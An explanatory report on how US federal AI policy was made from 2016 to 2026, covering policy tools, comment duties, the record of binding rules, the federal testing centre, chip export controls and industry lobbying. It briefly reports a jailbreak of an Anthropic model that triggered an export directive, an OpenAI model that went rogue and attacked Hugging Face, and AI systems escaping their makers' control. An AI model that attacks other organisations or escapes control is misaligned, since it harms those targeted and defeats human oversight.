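# Do US administrations respond to independent AI safety groups? Advocacy and the record of light federal AI regulation

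## How federal AI policy is made and what it means to respond to outside groups

US federal AI policy consists of the laws, agency rules, presidential orders and informal agreements through which the government shapes how companies build and use artificial intelligence. Since 2016 the government has put few binding duties on AI developers. Over the same decade, the technology has advanced fast and a growing number of nonprofit organisations have asked for stricter rules, especially for frontier models, meaning those at or near the highest capability available at the time. People disagree about whether presidents and their officials respond to these organisations, partly because they dispute the facts and partly because they use "respond" to mean both taking a meeting and changing the law.

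### The tools of federal policy

Congress makes federal law, and the president and the agencies carry it out. The executive branch also makes much policy on its own, using tools that vary widely in strength. How easily a new president can reverse a predecessor's policy depends on the tool used to make it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump “Undo”?, & More from CRS*, a digest of work by Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

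| Tool | Who makes it | Does it bind AI companies? | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Yes | Congress passes another statute, or a court strikes it down |
| Agency rule | An agency acting under a power from Congress | Yes | The agency goes through rulemaking again, or Congress or a court overturns the rule |
| Executive order | The president | Usually not directly; it instructs federal agencies | Any later president can revoke it at once |
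| Request for information (RFI) | An agency or White House office | No | There is nothing to undo |
| Voluntary commitment | Companies, usually at the White House's invitation | It creates no new regulatory duty | A company stops keeping it |
| Purchasing condition | Congress, the president or the agency that buys | Only companies that want the government's business | The buyer changes its terms, or a new order or statute does |
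| Preemption | Congress, or an agency acting under a statute | It removes state duties and may or may not add federal ones | Usually Congress changes the statute |

Statutes are the hardest of these to obtain. Agency rules have nearly the same force. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) quotes a 1987 federal appeals court ruling that a valid rule binds people "to the same extent as a congressional statute". Making a rule is slow. The agency publishes a proposal, typically takes comments for at least 30 days, reviews them and publishes a final rule, which in most cases cannot take effect for another 30 days. During this process, a White House office reviews significant rules for their costs and their fit with the president's preferences. Repealing a rule takes the same steps as making one, so a new president cannot revoke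 it just by signing an order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) lists speed as the main attraction of executive orders and easy reversal as one of their main weaknesses. For example, President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office.

An executive order has the force of law only where the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power to issue it (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). Congress can make an order harder to reverse by writing its terms into a statute, as it did with sanctions on Russia. Congress can also cancel an order, but it seldom does, because a president who agrees can revoke the order alone and one who disagrees can veto the bill.

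An executive order can also bind agencies without binding companies. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models instructs the National Security Agency and two other bodies to build a classified benchmark for deciding which models qualify for early government review. Developers choose whether to take part in the review. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, the order expressly disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or pre-clearance.

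Administrations of both parties have also relied on voluntary commitments. In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made several promises to the Biden White House, including to test the security of their models before release, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The announcement had no enforcement terms, but the Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices and has treated broken public promises as deception before, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023).

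The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026 is of the same type. It commits the companies to internal controls and outside audits and leaves open whether to "codify these steps into laws and regulations" later, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". It is not legally enforceable, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), and has no penalties or standard for the auditors to apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

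The government is also a very large customer, and it can attach conditions to what it buys. Those conditions can change as fast as executive orders do. In 1992 the first President Bush required most federal contractors to post a notice telling workers that they need not join a union. Clinton cancelled the requirement in 1993, the second President Bush restored it in 2001 and Obama cancelled it again in 2009. The government can also use its purchasing to put pressure on a single company. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The designation barred defence contractors from using Anthropic's technology, and Anthropic sued.

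Preemption differs from the rest because it targets the states. Under the Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, so Congress can replace state AI laws with a national standard, or remove them and put little in their place. A president cannot do either by executive order without authority from a statute.

### Which comments the government must answer

Anyone can write to a federal agency about AI. Whether the agency owes a reply depends on the procedure under way.

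The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires an agency that proposes a rule to consider the comments it receives, but does not explicitly require the agency to answer them. *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin, 2025) traces how the courts added that requirement. For decades, judges treated an agency's silence on a serious objection as a sign that it had not reasoned properly, which was a ground for throwing out the rule. In 2015, the Supreme Court described responding as part of the procedure itself, writing in *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments".

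The duty covers only "significant" comments, so agencies can ignore those that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document. They can also reply to a comment without conceding its point. But outsiders can sue if an agency doesn't adequately answer a significant comment. In 2024 the Supreme Court halted a federal air-pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had not given a reasoned answer to the objection that the plan might stop being cost-effective if it covered fewer states. Four dissenting justices thought that only one comment in a very large file had raised the point, and ambiguously at best. Levin treats the case as a warning about the doctrine's drawbacks, but a small nonprofit with a good lawyer might see it as an opportunity.

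*Public Engagement in Rulemaking* (2018), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, distinguishes requests for information (RFIs) from later stages of rulemaking because agencies issue them while still deciding whether to act. An agency that has not proposed a rule has no general duty to answer comments, and there is usually no final decision that a disappointed commenter could challenge in court. The Conference, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, urges them to explain how RFI comments shaped any rule they later propose, but this advice is not binding.

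Federal agencies can ask for comments on AI policy without answering them or crediting the people who wrote them. When the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked in September 2025 which federal regulations were holding AI back, it warned in its *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that it "will not respond to individual submissions". In the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which preceded Trump's AI Action Plan, the government promised to consider comments but required every respondent to agree that it could reuse the contents "without attribution". The federal coordination office NITRD (2025) counted 10,068 responses. Aaronson's *Talking to a Brick Wall* (2025) found that under Biden, too, the agency responsible for a consultation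 on open AI models published a final report with no details of the public response.

### Who seeks influence

Independent safety groups are nonprofits or research bodies, outside government and the AI companies, that work on severe risks from advanced AI. Some of the better known are the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, and METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities. These groups worry about models that could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. They usually ask for testing before release and outside audits, and some want development to slow down or stop.

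AI safety groups belong to a wider class of civil-society groups, nonprofits that speak for some public interest. Others in this class include EPIC, which works on privacy, Common Sense Media, which works on children and technology, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, which works on discrimination. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, works on jobs and working conditions. These groups' aims overlap with those of the safety groups less than the shared label suggests. A bias audit can catch a screening program that unfairly rejects job applicants, but testing a model for weapons knowledge or deception is a separate task. An administration could therefore do everything child-safety campaigners ask without acting on any request about catastrophic risk.

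Many of these groups are impatient with promises. In *The White House AI Guidelines*, the consumer group Consumer Watchdog objected to the 2023 commitments because they were voluntary. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, welcomed them as a first step but said that binding regulation had to follow. His comments appear in CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

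The commercial groups include AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Trade associations such as the US Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and NetChoice represent many firms at once. They tend to favor voluntary standards, and they prefer one national policy to differing state laws. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs many young AI companies, argues that the law should regulate harmful uses of AI and not the development of models, because start-ups can least afford the cost of compliance. Companies and investors have far more money for lobbying than most nonprofits. Their positions differ, and some developers have asked for binding rules on themselves.

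### Five levels of response

When people say an administration responded to an outside group, they may mean any of five things: officials gave the group access, they acknowledged its view, they adopted its proposal, the proposal gained legal force, or it lasted.

In a hypothetical case, a safety group called the Lantern Institute wants the government to require AI developers to report serious accidents to the Commerce Department within three days. It sends the idea in reply to an RFI, and officials invite its director to a meeting, which gives it access. The department acknowledges the proposal by describing it, and the objections to it, in its report on the consultation. Six months later the president signs an order that sets up a reporting office and invites developers to use it. The government has now adopted the proposal, or a weak form of it, since reporting is voluntary. The proposal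 would have legal force only if Congress, or an agency authorized by Congress, required developers to report. If the next president revokes the order before that happens and the office closes, the proposal has not lasted either.

In practice, a group can see its idea adopted without meeting an official, and agencies often cite comments that they go on to reject. A policy can also last with little basis in law. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre opened under Biden in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and kept its core work largely unchanged, although the centre had no permanent legal standing, as Tom's Hardware noted.

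Even when a proposal passes all five tests, the group that made it may have had no influence. The Commerce Department might have been planning a reporting office before the Lantern Institute wrote in, or officials might have listened to a company that asked for the same thing. The second possibility is plausible in AI policy. When Trump signed the June 2026 order, OpenAI published a paper calling for a binding national framework, with mandatory government testing of the most powerful models before release and independent audits. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributed the position to a mix of real safety concern and business interest, since compulsory reviews favour large, well-funded developers. If Congress did make testing compulsory, both safety groups and OpenAI would have what they asked for, and the requests alone would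 not show which of them had influenced the decision.

The same caution applies to charges of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry's influence leads policy to serve that industry instead of the public. A rule that matches one group's preferences does not by itself establish capture, as Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) note in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, drawing on the political scientist Daniel Carpenter. Officials may have reached the same view for their own reasons.

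Better evidence exists, but all of it is fallible. If officials drop a public position soon after hearing from a group, or a policy contains an unusual feature that only one group had requested, that is some evidence of the group's influence. Successive drafts can help show when a change was made. Officials sometimes explain whom they listened to, but they have reasons to flatter some outsiders and to deny the influence of others. A group that talks an administration out of a bad idea may leave no evidence of its influence.

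There are four competing views of the federal record. One is that industry sets the policy and officials don't listen to independent groups. Another is that safety groups have had real influence, or even too much. A third, held by defenders of light federal regulation, is that officials weighed the case for more rules and chose fewer. The fourth is that institutions and crises, such as a deadlocked Congress or an alarming new model, matter more than anyone's advocacy.

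## What the federal government has required of AI developers, 2016 to 2026

Between 2016 and 2026, the White House, Congress and the agencies produced many documents on AI. Most instructed federal agencies, and some asked companies for promises. Only a few ordered a developer to do anything, and the most drastic of those orders lasted 18 days.

### 2016 to 2021: studies, then a brake on new rules

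In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google-owned DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, years before most experts had thought it possible. That October the Obama White House published its main AI report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, and in December it added a study of automation and jobs. Neither report imposed any requirements. The October report advised agencies to regulate AI products under existing laws, such as those on aircraft and cars, and to adapt the rules where AI changed the risks. It noted that most respondents to the White House's request for information opposed broad regulation of AI research at that stage. No company was yet selling anything like a modern chatbot, so there was little frontier AI to regulate.

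President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2019), on 11 February 2019. In it, he told agencies to make AI research a budget priority, open federal data and computing power to researchers, and train workers. The order did not deal with products like GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced three days later and at first declined to release in full for fear of misuse. The order defines "artificial intelligence" as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", which, read literally, leaves out a model that a company builds with its own money.

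Trump also gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' rules and spending, 180 days to write guidance on regulating private uses of AI, but it took 21 months. The budget director, Vought, sent the memo, *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), to agency heads two weeks after Trump lost the 2020 election. Agencies now had to weigh costs against benefits and consider alternatives before regulating AI, according to the law firm Wiley's *New Guidance on AI Regulations as Federal Agencies Plan Transition*. Crowell & Moring's *The Government's Momentum in Ensuring Dominance in AI Continues* (2020) summarised the memo as putting innovation and growth first and directing agencies to avoid rules that hampered them. The same week, a letter to the acting chairman of the Consumer Product Safety Commission cited the memo as a reason not to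 hold AI to an "impossibly high standard". The first Trump administration therefore placed new duties on AI regulators but none on developers.

Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act as part of the annual defence bill, which became law on 1 January 2021, according to *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119* in the legal database Counsel Stack. Trump had vetoed the bill for reasons unrelated to its AI provisions, and Congress overrode the veto. The act set up a White House office to coordinate research, supported new research institutes and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write a framework for managing AI risks. NIST published the framework, which is voluntary for companies, in January 2023.

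### 2022 to January 2025: principles, promises and a duty to report

The Biden White House published its *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* in October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The Blueprint listed five protections people should have: safe and effective systems, freedom from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation when an automated system is in use, and a human alternative. Many of its examples came from hiring, credit, health care and policing. The Blueprint stated at the front that it was non-binding and was not government policy, so a job applicant rejected by a faulty screening program could not have sued under it.

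After the release of ChatGPT, and of GPT-4 in March 2023, officials turned their attention to the models themselves. The promises that seven companies made in July 2023 created no new regulatory duty. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October, was far more ambitious and fills 36 pages of the Federal Register (*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Even so, it is classed in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector (*Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*).

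One part of the order was binding on developers. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supplies, to require companies to report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. They had to describe the training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how it had performed in safety tests.

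This reporting requirement was a legal duty specifically for frontier developers, and it is the best evidence against the claim that the federal government never imposed one. But it was narrow. A company that reported alarming test results could still have released the model the next day, and no model publicly known in October 2023 had used enough computing power to trigger the requirement. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, so his officials could abandon the proposal without new rulemaking.

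### Since January 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14179 three days after the revocation. The order (Federal Register, 2025) makes it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump's advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that might obstruct this policy. The agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, and provide "all available exemptions" until they could do so. Trump also asked for an AI policy plan within 180 days, which became the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

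Little that came afterwards requires developers to do anything. Another order, issued in July 2025, bars federal agencies from buying language models that don't meet standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 Trump ordered a campaign against state AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to leave AI to existing regulators instead of creating a single new one, according to Gold's *The White House just laid out how it wants to regulate AI*. Congress included several AI provisions in its February 2026 spending act, but the ones described in Mondaq's *Congress Enacts AI Provisions In Five-Bill Spending Package* mostly require agencies to write reports, brief committees and organize their data.

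The administration then turned to voluntary schemes. Trump's June 2026 order invites companies to submit frontier models for testing, and officials settled the details in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The accord on "self-policing" followed in September.

| Date | AI at the time | Instrument | Did it bind AI developers? | In force in December 2026? |
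|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | AlphaGo had beaten a Go champion | Obama reports | No | They never had legal force |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 was three days away | Executive Order 13859 | No; it directed agencies | Apparently; no later president revoked it |
| November 2020 | GPT-3 wrote fluent text | Budget-office guidance | No; it restrained regulators | Apparently, though later policy has overtaken it |
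| January 2021 | As above | National AI Initiative Act | No; research and voluntary standards | Yes |
| October 2022 | Image generators had reached the public | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | No | It never had legal force |
| October 2022 | As above | Chip export controls | They bound chip sellers | Yes, after many changes |
| July 2023 | GPT-4 was four months old | Company commitments | No new duty | Each company decides |
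| October 2023 | Other labs were chasing GPT-4 | Executive Order 14110 | Only through the duty to report | No; Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| January 2025 | Models had begun to reason step by step | Executive Order 14179 | No; it removed obstacles | Yes |
| May 2025 | Convincing fake images were easy to make | TAKE IT DOWN Act | It bound platforms and people who post images | Yes |
| December 2025 | AI agents handled hours of coding work | Executive Order 14365, on state laws | No | Yes |
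| June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit software flaws | Order on testing frontier models | No | Yes |
| June 2026 | As above | Export-control directive to Anthropic | Yes, one company | No; withdrawn after 18 days |
| September 2026 | An OpenAI model had hacked another AI company | White House accord | No | Yes, as a promise |

### Where federal law does bind

Chip exports are an exception to this record of light regulation. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred companies from selling the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence, and it has rewritten the limits several times since. In January 2025 Biden added a much wider scheme sorting more than 100 countries into tiers. Trump's officials rescinded it that May, just before it took effect, after complaints from chipmakers and foreign governments, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs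 on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. They kept limits on sales to China and Russia, and in late 2026 members of both parties wanted to tighten the controls through the annual defence bill, as Lau, Frame and colleagues reported in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

Chip controls are binding, costly and durable, but they are meant to limit who gets the hardware. They place no requirements on a company that trains a dangerous model in California on chips it bought legally.

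For two and a half weeks in June 2026, the government applied export law directly to AI models. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with extra safeguards against misuse for hacking. On 12 June the government directed the company to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

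The trigger was a "jailbreak", a way round the model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon found it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It also said that the flaws the jailbreak exposed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, and the letter contained no evidence that could be used to check its account. The company added that the government should have the power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute with clear procedures.

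The Commerce Department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again after two weeks, and on 30 June it withdrew its binding controls in return for another set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases and report malicious use, according to a letter by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick quoted in Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*.

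The episode shows that the federal government can stop a frontier release within hours, without a new law, if it is willing to interpret an existing one broadly. It also gives reason to doubt that companies' voluntary cooperation is entirely voluntary. That same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. This was only a request, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a Senate bill that would require approval before every release as a formal version of what the administration already did. That description may go too far, since no published rule requires approval, but a list of legal instruments probably understates how much pressure companies were under by then.

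Congress has passed one notable statute on a harm that AI makes worse. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Since May 2026 it has also required online platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this rule. The act does not require a company that builds an image generator to test it or prevent it from producing such images, unless the company also runs a platform that the act covers.

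Regulators have also applied much older laws to AI:

- The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical AI as it reviews other devices. In 2018 it allowed the sale of a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the image, and it has since authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI.
- The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems since 2021.
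- The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that a 1991 law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices.
- The FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, in a 2023 settlement over false matches that had led staff to accuse innocent customers. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, among them OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to hand over information about how their companion chatbots affect children.

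Some of these duties are heavier than anything in Biden's order. A company that wants to sell a diagnostic program may need the FDA's permission first, and some safety groups want the same rule for frontier models. But the existing duties depend on what a product does or what its maker says about it. None requires a developer, before releasing a general-purpose model or using it internally, to find out whether it could help someone build a weapon or to keep it from escaping human control. "Minimal" fairly describes federal safety requirements for frontier models, but not federal regulation of AI as a whole.

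The effect of the FTC's powers also depends on its leaders' willingness to use them. In December 2025 the commission set aside a year-old settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake product reviews, and cited the AI Action Plan as a reason.

### The testing centre and its three names

The only federal body whose main job is to test frontier models has no power to stop their release. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute (AISI), inside NIST. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test new models before release, though no law required them to.

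On 3 June 2025 Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that "censorship and regulations" had been presented as national security measures. The Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* called this a sharp departure from Biden's approach. But the centre was still to test models for help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons, and to work through voluntary standards and agreements. It was also to pay more attention to foreign models.

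In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and had told the government to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

Congress gave the centre $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, while frontier models improved greatly. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the British institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The budget ratios probably differ because Transformer also counts half of a $10 million loan from a federal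 technology fund, which brings the American total for the year to about $15 million.

Transformer, an AI news site whose main funder is the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, considers CAISI to have little influence, though its staff include some of the strongest technical experts in Washington. CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June shutdown, but its findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. Presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders had more influence on it. No law requires officials or companies to act on CAISI's results.

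In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The next director resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since filled in. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By October the White House was planning to bring three of the centre's senior officials under its own supervision, as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported.

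Many in Washington want the centre to be stronger. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law and give it $20 million a year. Obernolte thought the centre needed about $100 million, and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the committee in July that it could use more resources. The bill would make the centre harder to abolish but would not let it block a model. The bill had not become law by early December.

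### No general statute on frontier models

No other bill that would set general safety duties for frontier developers had become law either. On 1 September 2026, Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* noted that Congress had yet to pass a comprehensive framework. On 4 December, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, carried by WPXI, that several bills and drafts were in circulation, with no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Hashim and colleagues describe three of them that would let the government block dangerous models.

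The binding safety duties on frontier developers in the United States come from state law. California has required large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. All three states allow developers to meet some of these duties by complying with equivalent federal standards, Morrison Foerster found. The federal government has not yet written binding standards that would qualify.

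### What followed each burst of progress

Over the past decade, official activity picked up after most advances in AI, but none led to a lasting, binding federal rule for frontier developers. The Obama report came seven months after AlphaGo's victory. In 2020, GPT-3 made it clear that larger models would keep getting better at writing, and the budget office finished guidance that made new rules harder to issue. ChatGPT's release led within a year to the company commitments and then to Biden's order, which included a reporting requirement. That requirement came closest to being a lasting rule, but it ended when the presidency changed hands.

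The next advance in AI coincided with a loosening of federal requirements. OpenAI had shown in late 2024 that models could solve much harder problems by reasoning at length, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap rival on the day Trump revoked Biden's order. The timing was accidental, since Trump had promised the revocation during the campaign. But the new administration treated foreign competition as a reason to remove requirements, so faster progress does not always make officials more inclined to regulate.

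The federal government reacted faster in 2026. Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and by mid-June the government had issued a voluntary testing order and a binding directive against one company. In July OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had gone rogue and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The September accord followed more reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control. At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, companies that had signed the voluntary accord agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

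## The view that industry sets the policy and independent groups go unheard

One explanation for this record is that AI companies wanted it. They have far more people and money in Washington than anyone else, the argument goes, so officials mostly hear from the firms that new rules would restrict. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), researchers at the consumer group Public Citizen, blame a surge of mostly corporate lobbyists that "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI".

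The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, is more concerned with who owns the infrastructure. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes an essay in which Meredith Whittaker and the institute's directors, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, argue that almost every AI start-up and research lab depends on Microsoft, Amazon or Google for computing power and customers. If so, a government that wants a strong national AI industry would have good reason to keep those three companies happy even if they did no lobbying.

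A coalition of consumer, labour and environmental groups made a similar complaint about Trump's AI Action Plan. According to *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), the coalition published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" and described the official plan as "written by Big Tech interests".

### Counting the lobbyists

American lobbyists must report their clients and the subjects they lobby on. Tanglis and O'Grady searched the reports filed with the House of Representatives from 2020 through 2025 for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles, data centres and a few related terms such as facial recognition. About 90% of the lobbyists they found in 2025 mentioned AI itself.

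The number of AI lobbyists hardly changed until 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and then rose quickly, as Tanglis and O’Grady found:

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyists who reported working on AI issues | 1,332 | 3,570 |
| Share of all federal lobbyists | 11% | 26% |
| Clients with AI lobbyists | 304 | 1,024 |
| Lobbyist–client pairs | 1,672 | 6,110 |

The last row counts lobbyist-client pairs, so a lobbyist who works for five companies counts five times. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 5,016 of the 6,110 pairs in 2025, or 82%. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists (91), followed by Microsoft (63) and Meta (55). The 30 largest clients were all companies or trade groups. Independent safety groups make up only part of the other 18%, which also includes unions, universities and other nonprofits.

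These counts of people are a poor measure of effort. A lobbyist who spent the year on corporate tax and mentioned AI in one report counts as much as someone who worked only on AI. The search also missed some relevant work, such as lobbying on data centres that a company had described as "energy infrastructure". Neither problem is likely to reverse a ratio of more than four to one.

### Money for lobbying and elections

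AI developers' lobbying budgets have grown too. In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each figure was a company record. The watchdog Project On Government Oversight put the combined total higher, at about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, in *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods.

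Older technology companies spend more on lobbying, but their budgets cover many subjects besides AI. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (UA.News, 2026).

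The growth is coming from the newer firms. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in previous years, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Eleven technology, social media and AI companies and their trade associations spent a total of $20 million in the first three months of the year, according to Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026).

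Companies and their executives have put much larger sums into elections. They give mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president and from investors in the company. Public First started a few months later to oppose it and has the support of people linked to Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the Public First network $1 million, and the company gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit on condition that it did not use the money for campaigning.

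The two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to an Intercept analysis cited in Arab 48's *شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي تضخ ملايين الدولارات للتأثير في انتخابات الكونغرس الأميركي* (2026). Much of the fight was over one New York district, where spending for and against Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written a state AI safety bill, reached $21.3 million. Meta has its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project, which it set up in 2025 to support candidates in state elections.

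Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Public First's spending shows this is an exaggeration. The money may also have become less useful over the year. Before the November general election, the two networks spent only about $8.5 million, and about 5% of their direct spending went to competitive races. The Intercept linked the decline to public anger about data centres and jobs. In a Data for Progress poll of more than 3,000 likely voters, about three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate backed by AI super PACs.

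### How influence could become capture

A company can spend heavily on lobbying and get nothing for it, so Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, call a policy captured only if it goes against the public interest and industry brought it about through an identifiable channel. The economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory was about established firms that seek strict rules to keep competitors out. Wei and colleagues also include firms that seek weak rules or none.

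The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to find out which channels AI companies use to influence policy. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, think-tank researchers and advocates. Four interviews were with people from European or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible channels and asked which mattered most.

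| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Influence which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Press their case in meetings, at events and through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers and supply the computing power they need | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold some facts and publicise others | 9 |
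| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to executives and engineers | 7 |
| Media capture | Pay for sponsored content and host events with news outlets | 7 |

Only four experts considered donations an important channel at the time, though a fifth expected them to become one. Leading the Future did not yet exist.

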